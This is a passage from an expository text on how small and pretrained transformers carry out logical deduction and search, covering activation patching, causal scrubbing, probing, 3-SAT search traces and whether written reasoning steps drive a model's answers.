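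Adding the paired problems raised the score to 55.4%, which could reflect errors in one direction or both. Testing the prediction for the stronger networks would require separate accuracy figures for provable and unprovable queries.

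## Interventions that test which algorithm a small model runs

To find out whether a network uses the information a probe can read from its activations, researchers have to change an activation and see what happens to the answer. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues did this for a small transformer that finds paths in trees in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024).

### Paths as proofs

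Each problem is a binary tree with 16 nodes. The prompt lists the edges from parent to child in random order, then names a leaf as the goal, then the root. The network has to write the path from the root to the goal. Maltoni and Ferrara (2025), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, who later repeated the training, give this example with root 4 and goal 9:

4→8, 4→13, 8→2, 8→11, 2→5, 5→9, 13→10, 10→12, 12→3, 12→0, 11→7, 11→15, 15→6, 6→14, 6→1.

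An edge such as 4→8 acts like the rule "4 gives 8", so the path 4, 8, 2, 5, 9 is a proof of 9 from the fact 4. The first step is the hard one because 4 has two children and only one leads to 9. Plain forward chaining doesn't help with this choice because every node follows from the root, so it would mark all 16. Backward chaining is easy because each node has only one parent, so the path can be traced from 9 back through 5, 2 and 8 to 4. The network has to do most of this tracing before it writes anything.

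Brinkmann and colleagues trained a transformer with six layers, one attention head per layer, a causal mask and 1.2 million weights on 150,000 trees. It wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees.

### Swaps that should change the answer, and swaps that shouldn't

If the network runs backward chaining at the last position of the prompt, layer 1 would copy the goal there, and each later layer would add the parent of the node that the previous layer added. In the example, layers 1 to 5 would add nodes 9, 5, 2, 8 and 4, in that order.

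Patching can test this by giving a layer the wrong node. If we replace layer 3's output with its output from a run where it found node 10 instead of 2, layer 4 should look up the parent of 10, which is 13, and the network's first step should be 13 instead of 8.

Geiger and colleagues call this kind of swap an *interchange intervention*, and used it in their example with the sum of three numbers. Before testing a hypothesis, they search the network for places that could hold the hypothesis's variables. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) measures how closely a network matches an algorithm by the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps that give the predicted output. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a network that always answers correctly but does not give the predicted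 output after some of these swaps. Such a failure is evidence only against the proposed locations, because the network may store the same variable somewhere else.

Brinkmann and colleagues relied mainly on a method that makes the opposite kind of swap. *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes replacing an activation with one that should carry the same information, so the answer should stay the same. For layer 3 in the example, we could take the replacement from a tree with the edges 2→7 and 7→12 and the goal 12. Node 2 is again two edges above the goal, so the hypothesis implies that layer 3 has the same output in both trees. If the output also carried something else that the answer depended on, the swap would affect the answer.

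The full method makes as many of these swaps as the hypothesis allows in a single run. It also replaces every activation that is irrelevant under the hypothesis with one from a random input. Setting these activations to zero would be simpler, but it could put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, which alone might reduce performance.

### How much performance survives

Brinkmann and colleagues measure the result of scrubbing as

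$$\frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{random}}}.$$

Each $L$ is an average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct next token. $L_{\text{model}}$ is the loss of the untouched network, $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ its loss after the swaps, and $L_{\text{random}}$ the loss of a guesser that gives every token the same probability. The vocabulary has 35 tokens, so $L_{\text{random}} = \ln 35 \approx 3.56$. If the untouched network had a loss of 0.02 and the swaps raised it to 0.09, the score would be

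$$\frac{0.09-3.56}{0.02-3.56} \approx 0.98,$$

meaning that 98% of the performance survived. If the swaps made the network confidently wrong, with a loss of 6, the score would be about −0.69.

A network can lose important information and still score fairly high. Suppose the swaps removed everything the network had worked out about the goal, but it could still recognise the current node's two children and guess between them. Its loss would be $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, and it would still score 81%. Its average score over a whole path would be even higher, because many nodes have only one child and need no guess. So only scores close to 100% are good evidence on this task.

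Scrubbing also can't test hypotheses about a head that has no effect on the answer, because swapping that head's output changes nothing and any hypothesis about it scores 100%. Redwood Research acknowledges that the method can't eliminate every wrong hypothesis, since it tests only whether the network and the hypothesis treat the same inputs as equivalent. Interchange interventions are stricter here because they test whether a swap produces the particular new answer that the hypothesis predicts.

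### Climbing one level per layer

The network's first layer combines information about the two nodes of each edge. Brinkmann and colleagues trained linear probes to read the whole edge from the position of the parent or the child, and to read the goal from the positions where the network outputs the path. They scored the probes with F1, which is 1 if a probe finds every correct item with no false positives.

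| Probe target | Position | F1 before layer 1 | F1 after layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | Parent | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Edge | Child | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| Goal | Path | 0.03 | 1.00 |

The edge can be read only at the child because the parent comes first in the text and the causal mask stops information from passing back from the child. Wang and colleagues found the same first step in their rule-chaining networks.

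The remaining five layers can each move one level up the tree. Brinkmann and colleagues describe a *deduction head*, which finds the edge whose child is the latest node and copies that edge's parent to the last position. To test this, they replaced each head's output with its output on another tree that had the same node at the relevant distance above the goal. For paths of up to five edges, one less than the number of layers, the model kept close to 100% of its performance, which is too high for a network guessing between children.

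On longer paths, the hypothesis still explained most of what the heads in the first four layers did, but it didn't fit the last two layers. The same swaps in those layers made the network give wrong answers with high confidence, so on long paths these two heads must carry something besides the next node up.

### What happens on longer paths

A tree with 16 nodes can have a path of up to 15 edges, far more than the network can climb in five layers at one level per layer. The network partly makes up for this by climbing from several nodes in parallel. It does the extra climbing at positions it no longer uses for anything else, such as commas or tokens whose content it has already copied elsewhere. Brinkmann and colleagues call these positions *register tokens*.

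The register tokens come before the goal in the prompt, so the causal mask prevents them from using it, and each starts from a node that may not be useful. Position 36, for instance, usually starts from node 6, but picks another node if 6 is a leaf or hasn't appeared yet. The last layers then join the results. For example, they can combine a path from A through E to B, held by a register token, with a path from B through C to the goal, held by the last position. Joining rules before the query is known is rule composition, so on long paths the network seems to use composition as well as backward chaining.

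Probing and patching both support this account. After layer 4, a probe could read the stored stretches from the register tokens with an F1 of 0.93. The researchers had inferred from the attention weights which stretch each token should hold. They then replaced the register tokens' contents with those from another tree and measured how far the network's preference for the correct next node fell. The swap had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, almost none at five, and a clear effect beyond that, where the network should start to need the extra stretches. However, the stretches didn't fully determine the network's answers.

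As a fallback, the network also prefers children that aren't leaves. The heads in the last two layers attend to every edge except those that start at the current node. Each edge they attend to raises its parent's score and lowers its child's. These effects roughly cancel out for most inner nodes, while leaves elsewhere in the tree only have their scores lowered. A child of the current node avoids this reduction, so it gets a higher score if it has children of its own. Probes for the current node's children had an F1 of 0 after layer 4, 0.48 after layer 5 and 0.98 after layer 6, which fits a mechanism in the last two layers.

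This fallback is a shortcut. At the root of the example tree, it can't exclude 13 because neither 8 nor 13 is a leaf. It does better on long paths because the trees are small. A path of 12 edges uses 13 of the 16 nodes and leaves only three for side branches, so a wrong turn often leads straight to a leaf. The same preference would be much less useful in a larger tree with longer side branches.

Brinkmann and colleagues repeated the scrubbing with this fallback and the register tokens added to the hypothesis. The model then kept most of its performance at all path lengths. But to allow for these mechanisms, they left the relevant contributions to the last two layers unswapped, which made the test easier to pass. Keeping most of the performance is also weak evidence, because guessing between two children already scores 81%. The account of long paths is therefore less secure than the account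 of short ones. The causal tests also cover only prompts that list the edges from the leaves up to the root, although the network was trained on shuffled lists. Tian and colleagues' results suggest that the order could matter, because it determines which edges a position can combine.

### Why backward?

Brinkmann and colleagues' network runs a recognisable deduction algorithm, backward chaining, whereas Zhang and colleagues' construction uses forward chaining. If researchers had tested the network only for forward chaining, they would have found a mismatch and might have concluded that it relied on shortcuts.

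The network's direction probably depends heavily on the task. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025), a theoretical paper inspired by this network, points out that finding the path down from the root requires first finding the path up from the goal. In Maltoni and Ferrara's experiments, a two-layer network without feed-forward blocks reached only 54% accuracy when it had to write the path from root to goal, but 99.7% after two passes through the training data when it could write the path from goal to root. SimpleLogic doesn't favour backward chaining in this way, because several rules can have the same conclusion, and each can have several premises to prove. The tree network is therefore weak evidence of which direction a network would use there.

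*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* suggests why the network learned a shortcut as well as an algorithm. It found that training on graphs beyond a network's capacity rewarded guesses based on how many edges a node has. The tree network's fallback uses similar information, whether a node is a leaf, and matters most on paths that are too long for one climb. This is only an analogy, because the theory covers undirected graphs and a simplified network. A simple test would be to train the tree network on paths of at most five edges. If the explanation is right, the fallback should then be weaker or absent.

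### A partial replication

Maltoni and Ferrara retrained the same kind of network and found two problems in the published code and data. The code scored each token separately instead of requiring the whole path to be right. The program that generated the trees also numbered the nodes in a way that revealed part of the path to the goal. Away from that path, children always had higher numbers than their parents, so any edge from a higher number to a lower one had to start on the path.

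They fixed both problems, and the network still wrote 99.9% of paths correctly. They report that their experiments confirmed the original findings. However, they only inspected activations and attention without replacing any, so the causal evidence still comes only from the original network. They also don't explain how the network joins stretches.

In a different version of the task, where a network only had to answer whether the root was connected to the goal, it reached 80–90% with the clue in the data but 50–60% without it. Brinkmann and colleagues' network could have used the clue too. The scrubbing results make this unlikely on short paths, though, because the swapped activations came from trees with other edges and should have scrambled any such information.

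### Recovering an algorithm from attention

Brinkmann and colleagues needed a specific hypothesis in advance. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) introduced a method that first reconstructs the steps of a model's computation and then compares them with an algorithm. The models had to find the next node on a path from a start to a goal in a directed graph without cycles. Nodes could have several parents, so even the way back from the goal could branch.

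The researchers took more care to remove shortcuts. In simple random graphs, one or two steps of search are usually enough to choose the right branch, and a network trained on them did poorly when it had to look further ahead. They therefore generated "balanced" graphs, in which the wrong branches from the start are at least as long as the path to the goal. Preferring children that aren't leaves would help little on these graphs. They also added nodes and edges so that the number of edges at a node wouldn't reveal the answer.

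A six-layer network trained on 883 million balanced examples was nearly perfect on graphs of up to 41 nodes and searches of up to 20 steps. It had one attention head per layer and no causal mask. It couldn't have followed just one edge per layer, because the longest searches had far more steps than the network had layers.

To find out what it did instead, the researchers analysed one input at a time:

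1. They ran the network normally and recorded its activations and attention weights.
2. In the last layer, they set each attention weight at the final position to zero, then to a large value, and marked it as important if the score of the network's answer dropped enough.
3. They worked back through the earlier layers, marking weights that affected the answer or the important weights in the last layer.
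4. For each important weight, they changed the input, for example by replacing one node with a node that didn't appear in the graph. This showed which parts of the input had caused one position to attend to the other.
5. They put the results together, keeping only the operations that they could trace from the input to the answer.

The reconstructed steps fitted an algorithm called *path merging*. Each node's vector stores a set of nodes that it can reach or that can reach it. If node 3 is in the set of node 1, and node 5 is in the set of node 3, the network can add node 5 to the set of node 1. The sets can double in size with every layer. This is again rule composition, but carried out for all nodes in parallel, whereas Brinkmann and colleagues' network mainly works backward from the goal.

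Saparov and colleagues counted an input as explained if every node on the path reached the final position through an unbroken series of merges. They checked 2,000 inputs, 100 for each search length. Path merging explained almost all of them in the trained networks. They didn't find the algorithm when they applied the same analysis to an untrained network, a control they needed because a procedure with so many steps might detect merges in any network.

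The analysis shows that the network performs merges and that they affect the answer, but not that the network uses nothing else. The researchers discarded operations that fitted neither merging nor copying from a node reachable from the start or the goal, and they acknowledge that the network may use other algorithms or heuristics on some inputs. A scrubbing test could help by measuring how much performance remains when only the merges are left intact.

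The network also differs in its details from an ideal version of the algorithm. Many of its merges didn't join the largest sets available. It had more layers than it needed for the graphs it was trained on, so it didn't have to merge as fast as possible. This may explain why a network trained on searches of up to 12 steps could handle 13 and 14 but nothing longer, although the full algorithm could go further.

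Both networks worked with single-premise rules. Saparov and colleagues also wrote their graphs as English conditionals and found similar training behaviour, but each of these sentences also had only one premise. The experiments therefore don't test whether a network can apply a rule only after several premises have been established, as the Horn rules in SimpleLogic require.

### Larger graphs

Path merging became harder to learn as the graphs grew. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks from 14 sets of random starting weights for each maximum graph size. As that size increased, the share of networks that had learned the task after 236 million examples fell almost to zero. A lack of layers probably wasn't the cause, since eight layers of doubling would cover far more than the 20 steps that a six-layer network had already managed.

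Wider networks didn't solve the problem either. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, larger networks reached a mediocre solution sooner, but their size had no clear relation to how much training they needed to find the good one. All of these networks were tiny compared with language models. The researchers conclude that scale alone is unlikely to produce robust search, but they don't rule out that much larger models, or training that moves from easy to hard problems, would do better.

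Writing out the search made the task easier, and three layers were enough to learn the next step of a depth-first search, which follows one branch until it fails and then backs up. But training still became harder on larger graphs. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that two layers are enough for an efficient version of this search, and that training can find the solution if the first layer is fixed and the training graphs are suitably symmetric. Those conditions are much more favourable than the ones under which Saparov and colleagues trained their networks.

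## Written reasoning steps compared with an algorithm's trace

In the tree and graph experiments, researchers had to reconstruct intermediate results from activations. With chain of thought, the network writes these results out, so a program can check every step against the reference algorithm's *trace*, the list of steps that algorithm takes on the same problem. Different algorithms can leave different traces. For the query E in the A-to-G example, forward chaining writes C, D, E, while backward chaining starts from E and works back to A and B.

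A transformer that writes out its reasoning runs a separate forward pass for each step, so the number of layers and the complexity limits on a single pass no longer bound the length of a proof.

Most of the networks in this section learned from traces, so it's no surprise if their written steps resemble the algorithm's. The open questions are how exactly they carry out the steps on unfamiliar problems, and whether their answers depend on these steps.

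### A hand-designed transformer that guesses and backtracks

Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, designed a transformer for a harder problem than Horn deduction. In *3-SAT*, a formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins up to three statements or negated statements with "or". The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false makes every clause hold. For example:

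1. not A or B
2. not A or not B
3. A or C

Clause 1 is another form of the Horn rule "A gives B". Clause 3 isn't a Horn rule, because it leaves open which of the two statements holds. A solver may have to guess because of clauses like this.

The transformer writes out a search called DPLL, after the initials of its four inventors. It deduces whatever it can, guesses when it can't deduce anything, and reverses its latest guess when it runs into a contradiction. The order of guesses is free. If the first guess is A, the trace goes like this:

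1. Guess A. At the start, every clause has two ways to hold, so there is nothing to deduce.
2. Deduce B. With A true, clause 1 can hold only if B is true. (Clause 2 equally requires B to be false, and the transformer may write either.)
3. Backtrack, because clause 2 now fails.
4. Write "not A". This no longer counts as a guess, since A led to a contradiction.
5. Deduce C from clause 3.
6. Answer "satisfiable". All three clauses hold, whether B is true or false.

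If the transformer meets a contradiction and has no guess left to reverse, it answers "unsatisfiable".

Horn problems need only the deduction step, which is forward chaining when applied to facts and rules. To test the query E, one can add "not E" to the facts and rules and keep deducing. This leads to a contradiction exactly when E is provable. Rules with up to two premises fit the format directly, because "D and A give E" becomes the three-part clause "not D or not A or E".

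The construction checks all clauses in one forward pass. It stores each clause as a vector with one coordinate for every statement and one for every negation. In the order A, B, C, not A, not B, not C, clause 1 is (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0). A second vector has a 1 for everything that the current choices haven't made false. After the guess A, this vector is (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1). The dot product of the two counts the ways in which the clause can still hold:

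$$(0,1,0,1,0,0)\cdot(1,1,1,0,1,1) = 1.$$

Only one way is left, so the transformer can deduce B. Once it has written B, the second vector becomes (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1). Its product with clause 2, (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0), is 0, which is a contradiction.

An attention head finds such clauses by scoring each one as minus the number of ways it has left to be satisfied, so that it attends to the clause with the fewest. The start of the text has a fixed score of −0.5, so the head attends there unless some clause has no ways left. What the head copies therefore shows whether there is a contradiction.

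The construction has seven layers with up to five attention heads each, for any number of statements $p$. Only the width of its vectors grows, in proportion to $p$. It can write up to $p \cdot 2^{p+1}$ tokens, since no known method solves 3-SAT quickly in every case. In practice, deduction greatly shortens the search. On the formulas that Pan and colleagues tried, the trace never exceeded $8p \cdot 2^{0.08p}$ tokens. For 20 statements, that limit is about 485 tokens, compared with a worst case of about 42 million.

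To check the design, the researchers wrote PARAT, a tool that turns ordinary array code into transformer weights. They used it to compile a network for up to 20 statements and 88 clauses, and the network got every formula right in 51 test sets of 2,000 formulas.

The compiled network depends on sharp attention, which a scaling factor controls, as in Zhang and colleagues' construction. With a factor of 17.5 or more, the network made no errors on the test sets Pan and colleagues used for this check. With lower factors it made errors, which were more frequent on formulas with more statements.

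### Networks trained on search traces

Pan and colleagues also trained networks on traces in the same format, produced by an ordinary solver. The networks used the architecture of the language model LLaMA in two small sizes, and each training set contained 500,000 formulas. They trained some networks on formulas with 6 to 10 statements and others on formulas with 11 to 15.

Random 3-SAT formulas tend to be satisfiable when they have few clauses per statement and unsatisfiable when they have many, with the change at about 4.26 clauses per statement. The researchers kept all formulas close to this ratio so that counting clauses would help little. Three generators produced the formulas. The "marginal" set consists of pairs of formulas that differ in one token, with one satisfiable and the other not. The "random" set has no such pairs. In the "skewed" set, some statements are more common than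 others, and each statement appears mostly negated or mostly not negated.

The table gives results in percent for 11 to 15 statements. A trace counts as correct only if every token follows the rules of DPLL, but the network may make its guesses in any order.

| Trained on | Answer, marginal | Answer, random | Answer, skewed | Trace, marginal | Trace, random | Trace, skewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
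| Marginal | 99.82 | 99.11 | 99.41 | 98.66 | 98.56 | 97.02 |
| Random | 99.89 | 99.75 | 99.74 | 97.57 | 97.99 | 95.98 |
| Skewed | 99.81 | 99.55 | 99.48 | 86.06 | 91.70 | 91.51 |

The answers hardly change from one generator to another. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues' BERT, which answered SimpleLogic queries in one pass, did much worse when the generator changed.

The traces are less reliable than the answers. The network trained on skewed formulas got 99.81% of the marginal formulas right but wrote a fully correct trace for only 86.06%. A correct trace always ends in the correct answer, so on nearly 14% of these formulas the network gave the right answer after at least one wrong step.

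Many wrong steps in this task probably don't change the final answer. Suppose that after writing "not A" in the three-clause example, the network adds B as if it had deduced it. This breaks the rules because no clause requires B, but the formula is still found satisfiable. If a formula is unsatisfiable, every branch of the search fails, so a network that wrongly skips a branch can still reach the right answer. Skipping a branch can cause a wrong answer only when the formula is satisfiable and all its solutions lie in that branch.

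Long traces also make the standard hard to meet. A network that errs independently on one token in a thousand would write a 100-token trace without error only about 90% of the time.

### Larger formulas

The accuracy of Pan and colleagues' trained networks dropped sharply once formulas had more statements than those in the training data, while the compiled network made no errors on formulas with up to 20, the size its weights were built for. The researchers had renumbered the statements during training so that the trained networks saw the tokens for all 20, which rules out unfamiliar tokens as the cause of the drop. Some of the wrong answers may be unfinished searches, because reaching the text length limit without an answer counts as wrong.

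Pan and colleagues regard the drop as consistent with their theory, in which the size of the transformer depends on the number of statements. But lack of room for a few more statements is unlikely to be the problem, because the construction needs vectors whose length is a small multiple of the number of statements, and even the smaller trained network has vectors of 512 numbers. Attention that isn't sharp enough is a more plausible cause. Nothing in training on 15 statements would make the network's attention sharper than those formulas require, and the compiled network also failed more on larger formulas when its attention wasn't sharp enough. Positions further along in the text than any in training could also cause errors.

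The evidence for a match with DPLL is therefore good within the training sizes and poor beyond them. It also comes only from what the trained networks wrote, because Pan and colleagues didn't look inside them to see whether they count the remaining ways to satisfy a clause, as the construction does.

### Forward-chaining traces on SimpleLogic

SimpleLogic allows a more direct comparison between writing out steps and answering in one pass. In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a transformer on problems from RP, one of Zhang and colleagues' generators, and tested them on problems from the other, LP. One version had to answer in one pass, while the other first wrote a forward-chaining trace.

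In one example, the rules are "If wrong and frail then impartial" and "If frail then grumpy", the only fact is "frail", and the query is "grumpy". The trace lists the fact, copies the second rule, adds "grumpy" as a new fact, then lists both facts before giving the answer. At each step, the network only has to find a rule whose premises are on the latest list.

With traces, accuracy was 1.0 on RP and 0.999 on LP, both rounded. György and colleagues stress that this isn't exact learning, since an exact forward chainer would make no errors on either set.

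The format of the trace may have helped. Vompa and Tammet's eight-layer network also wrote forward-chaining steps after training on RP, but reached 97.4% on LP. The two experiments differ in other ways, so they don't isolate the effect of repeating the list of facts. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence that such repetition matters. In its experiments, transformers walked through a tree and decided when they had visited all the children of a node. When the visited children were scattered over the earlier text, the chance of a correct decision fell roughly as $r^k$, where $r$ is the chance of retrieving one item and $k$ is the number of children. With $r = 0.99$ and 32 children, that would be 72%. Listing the visited children at the current step solved the problem.

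It isn't surprising that a few errors survive training. György and colleagues consider two rules for comparing numbers of $m$ binary digits, "at least as large" and "larger". The rules disagree only when the numbers are equal, which happens with probability $2^{-m}$ for random pairs. The researchers prove that with fewer than $2^m/2$ random examples, any learner will fail to identify at least one of the two rules with a probability of at least one quarter. For 20 digits, that threshold is more than half a million examples, although a learner that picked the wrong rule would be wrong on only about one pair in a million. A network that has learned to apply Horn rules almost correctly could likewise need a very large number of examples to eliminate its remaining errors.

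Training can move a network away from an exact solution. György and colleagues cite a 2023 talk by Guy Van den Broeck, one of the researchers behind SimpleLogic, who started from weights that solved a logical reasoning problem exactly. Further training on examples of the same problem could make the solution inexact. György and colleagues suspect the loss function, because changing the weights can still lower the loss after every training answer is right. If they are right, a small difference from the construction need not come from the starting weights or a lack of layers.

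### Kinds of wrong steps

A written proof can go wrong in several ways that a score for the final answer doesn't distinguish. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) drew the steps of a solution as a graph, with arrows from each result to the results that depend on it. They then checked whether each step's inputs were right and whether the step itself was right.

Here are three wrong steps that a model might write for the A-to-G problem, where the rules are "A and B give C", "C gives D", "D and A give E" and "F gives G":

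| Written step | Inputs right? | Step valid? | Result right? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, so F | yes | no | no | local error |
| F, so G | no | yes | no | propagated error |
| A, so D | yes | no | yes | right result from a wrong step |

The first step uses a rule that doesn't exist. The second applies a real rule correctly, but to a statement that the model should never have proved. If the query is G, the answer is wrong, even though the last step is valid. In the third step, D is provable, but not from A alone. A model that goes on to derive E from D and A will answer the query E correctly, and only a check of the steps will reveal the mistake. (Dziri and colleagues call this a restoration error.)

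A forward chainer that stops too early makes none of these errors. Each type suggests a different cause. Local errors show that the model doesn't apply single rules reliably. If propagated errors dominate, most steps are sound and a few early mistakes cause most of the errors. Right results from wrong steps suggest that the model gets some results another way, perhaps from memory or a shortcut.

Dziri and colleagues applied this scheme to multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimisation problem. Propagated errors were usually more common than local ones. The study tested models from 2023, so its error classification is more useful today than its scores. GPT-4, for example, got 59% of three-digit multiplications right, which is weak evidence about current systems.

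A proof can also fail even when every step is valid. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2023) introduced PrOntoQA, a set of deduction problems that a model can't answer from general knowledge because they use made-up categories. The sentences follow a simple grammar, so a program can translate each written step into logic, then check whether the step follows from what came before and whether it belongs to the proof of the query.

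The GPT-3 models of the time mostly wrote valid steps. Their main weakness was choosing which valid step to take. When several rules applied, a model often followed one that did not lead to the query and then failed to return to one that did. In the A-to-G problem with the extra rule "A gives H", the step to H is valid but does not help prove E.

A useless step does no harm in forward chaining, because the algorithm continues until it has applied every rule it can. Backward chaining wouldn't take the step. A model that derives H and then stops searching matches neither algorithm. It applies single rules as forward chaining does but doesn't keep track of what remains to be tried.

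### Does the answer depend on the written steps?

Even a flawless proof may have nothing to do with how the network got its answer, because the network could compute the answer internally and write the steps alongside. This is a real possibility for rule chaining, since Vompa and Tammet's 128-layer network answered practically every LP problem up to depth 6 without writing anything. When it does write out a proof for such a problem, it may not need the proof to find the answer. The steps matter more where a network can't do without them, for example on deeper problems, where Vompa and Tammet's networks were more accurate with chain of thought.

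Pan and colleagues' experiment also produced right answers after flawed traces. Harmless errors in the traces are a more likely explanation there than guessing, because the marginal formulas come in near-identical pairs with opposite answers, which makes the answer hard to guess without searching.

One way to test this is to adapt patching to text, changing a written step instead of an activation and checking whether the next step changes as the algorithm requires. In the three-clause example, the construction writes C after "not A". If we replace "not A" with "not C", clause 3 requires A, so the next step should be A. A network that had computed its solution before writing the steps might still write C.

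The opposite test keeps the current state fixed and changes the search steps that led to it. In Pan and colleagues' construction, once the transformer has copied the choices it keeps after backtracking, its next step depends only on the formula and the current choices. Earlier failed attempts remain in the text but should not affect that step.

Phua and colleagues ran this second test on transformers with six layers and about six million weights, trained on 5,000 solver traces for 3-SAT formulas with 50 statements. An outside program carried out the deductions and reported contradictions, so the transformer only had to choose the next guess or decide to backtrack. The researchers collected 28,420 pairs of situations with the same current state, token for token, but different earlier searches. The transformer's preferred action agreed in only 71% of the pairs on average, so something other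 than the written state changed its choice in more than a quarter of them.

Some of this disagreement may be harmless, because a correct search can make its guesses in any order. But the decision to backtrack should depend only on whether the current state contains a contradiction. Phua and colleagues therefore tested that decision separately, and the transformer became noticeably worse at it when they removed the earlier steps from the text. It had partly relied on those steps to recognize dead ends, although the contradiction was visible in the current state.

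This reliance on history also affected whole searches. The transformer solved 16.5% of the formulas when given the full text, but 4.8% when given only the formula and the current state. A second version, trained with attention that couldn't reach earlier steps of the search, solved 93.4% of the formulas from the current state. Its choices agreed in all the pairs because its design guaranteed that they would. Both versions had learned from the same traces, so the traces contained enough information to learn a method based on the state, but training without the attention restriction had produced a different method.

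These results don't show that Pan and colleagues' networks relied on history in the same way. Those networks were larger, trained on a hundred times as many traces, and tested on formulas with at most 20 statements. Their answers were also highly accurate, which would be hard to achieve with such unreliable backtracking. But nearly correct traces alone couldn't reveal such a dependence. In ordinary use, the history and the state always appear together, so a network that relies on both can write the same steps as one that uses only the state.

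## Pretrained language models on short deductions

Researchers trained nearly all the networks discussed so far on the deduction task itself, and some of them on traces of the reference algorithm. A pretrained language model mostly learns to predict ordinary text, so if it runs a recognisable deduction algorithm, nobody taught it that algorithm on purpose. These models are also much larger, so the most detailed study of how they deduce uses a very small problem.

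### Two rules and three facts

In *A Implies B* (2024), Hong, Dikkala and colleagues gave three pretrained models problems of this form:

- Rules: A or B gives C; D gives E.
- Facts: A is true; B is false; D is true.
- Query: C.

The rule "A or B gives C" becomes two Horn rules, "A gives C" and "B gives C". Other problems have "A and B give C" instead. The model has to write a minimal proof, which for the "or" rule cites the fact A, then the rule, then the conclusion that C is true. One round of forward chaining answers every query.

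Each prompt began with a few solved examples. On the "or" problems, Mistral-7B wrote a correct proof about 70% of the time and Gemma-2-9B about 83%. Both models did worse on the "and" problems, so the researchers studied them only on "or". Gemma-2-27B reached 86% on the full set of problems, although an appendix describes its accuracy as nearly perfect.

The analysis focuses on the first word of the proof. To write "A" as the first word, the model must already have found the relevant rule and the fact that makes it apply. When a model failed on an "or" problem, its first word was wrong.

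Changing the query from C to E changes the correct first word from A to D. In their patching experiments, Hong and colleagues copied one attention head's output from the run with query E into the run with query C and measured how far the model's preference moved from A towards D. A few heads had a large effect, while the feed-forward blocks had little effect, apart from the one in the first layer.

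This shows that the heads are necessary. To test whether they are sufficient, the researchers ran the model on query C but fixed all the other heads, from the query onwards, to their outputs on query E. In the table, 1 means the model prefers the correct word as strongly as usual, and −1 means it prefers the other word just as strongly.

| Heads left to work normally | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
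| None | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| The whole circuit | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Circuit without rule-locating heads | −0.97 | −1.02 |
| Circuit without mover heads | −0.40 | −0.99 |
| Circuit without fact-processing heads | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| Circuit without decision heads | −1.11 | −0.89 |

In Gemma-2-9B, the whole circuit has only 13 attention heads. The feed-forward blocks ran normally throughout the test, so it doesn't show that attention alone is enough.

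### From the query back to the facts

The circuit contains four kinds of head:

1. *Rule-locating heads* work at the position of the query. For the query C, they attend to the conclusion of "A or B gives C".
2. *Mover heads* carry this information to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins.
3. *Fact-processing heads* attend to the facts, mostly to the one that the proof needs.
4. *Decision heads* attend to the word that the model should write next.

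The researchers checked these roles with narrower swaps. In one, they exchanged the positions of the two rules, which doesn't affect the answer. They then took the activations that determine where the rule-locating heads look and copied them from the rearranged prompt into the original one. This should make the heads find the wrong rule, and the model's preference for the correct word did fall.

In Gemma-2-27B, the researchers found the same four kinds of head, along with some that attend to the words "and" and "or". Some of its fact-processing heads influence the output directly rather than through the decision heads. Limited computing power made this part of the study less thorough.

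Backward chaining works by going from the query to a rule and then to the facts. But every proof here uses a single rule, so we can't tell whether the models would repeat the procedure when a premise itself needs proving.

The evidence that the models find the right rule is also stronger than the evidence that they check the facts. The sufficiency test compares A with D, the first words of two different proofs, so a model that found the right rule and then picked A or B at random could still pass. Swapping the truth values of A and B does test that choice. The fact-processing heads responded to this swap, but in Mistral the strongest group of them moved the preference only about a third of the way.

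Mistral's accuracy is also inconclusive. If A and B are each equally likely to be true or false, a model that cites one at random will start correctly 75% of the time, because either is acceptable when their truth values match. Mistral scored 70% on these problems and 96% on queries about the rule with one premise, so it may often have found the right rule without reliably choosing the right fact.

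### What happens before the query

Hong and colleagues call this reasoning "lazy" because the circuit acts mainly after the query appears. Forward chaining would mark both C and E as proved, whichever one the query was about.

But the main experiment couldn't have detected such marks. The two prompts are identical up to the query, so with a causal mask, copying earlier activations from one to the other would change nothing. The fact-processing heads provide better evidence. After the query, they read the truth values from the facts, and they depend on the heads that find the rule.

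A model might still mark C and E in advance without using the marks. The marks would be of limited use here, because the proof has to start with a premise, and knowing that C holds doesn't determine whether to cite A or B. Probing for C and E at positions before the query would test forward chaining more directly.

A small transformer with three layers and three heads per layer, trained on a longer version of the task in which proofs need two rules, was 100% accurate. Mistral and Gemma-2-9B were far less accurate on the easier version. But the small model's components were harder to separate into steps. When the query was about the chain of single-premise rules, a linear probe at the query's position after layer 2 identified the start of that chain with over 97% accuracy. For queries about the other chain, the first two layers produced only a partial answer, which the third layer refined.

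The second layer sent the third a signal that indicated which kind of chain the query was about. Subtracting this signal made the network start the proof for the wrong chain. Adding it to problems about the other chain redirected the third layer's attention, but in over 90% of cases the network still didn't write the correct first word for the chain the signal indicated.

Hong and colleagues contrast the small network's early partial answers with the large models' lazy reasoning, but the small network doesn't clearly resemble forward chaining. When the query was about the "and" or "or" chain, probes at or after the query identified the start of the single-premise chain at most 32.7% of the time. The probes should have succeeded more often if the network had worked out both proofs and kept them available there.

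### Stages of evaluation in four models

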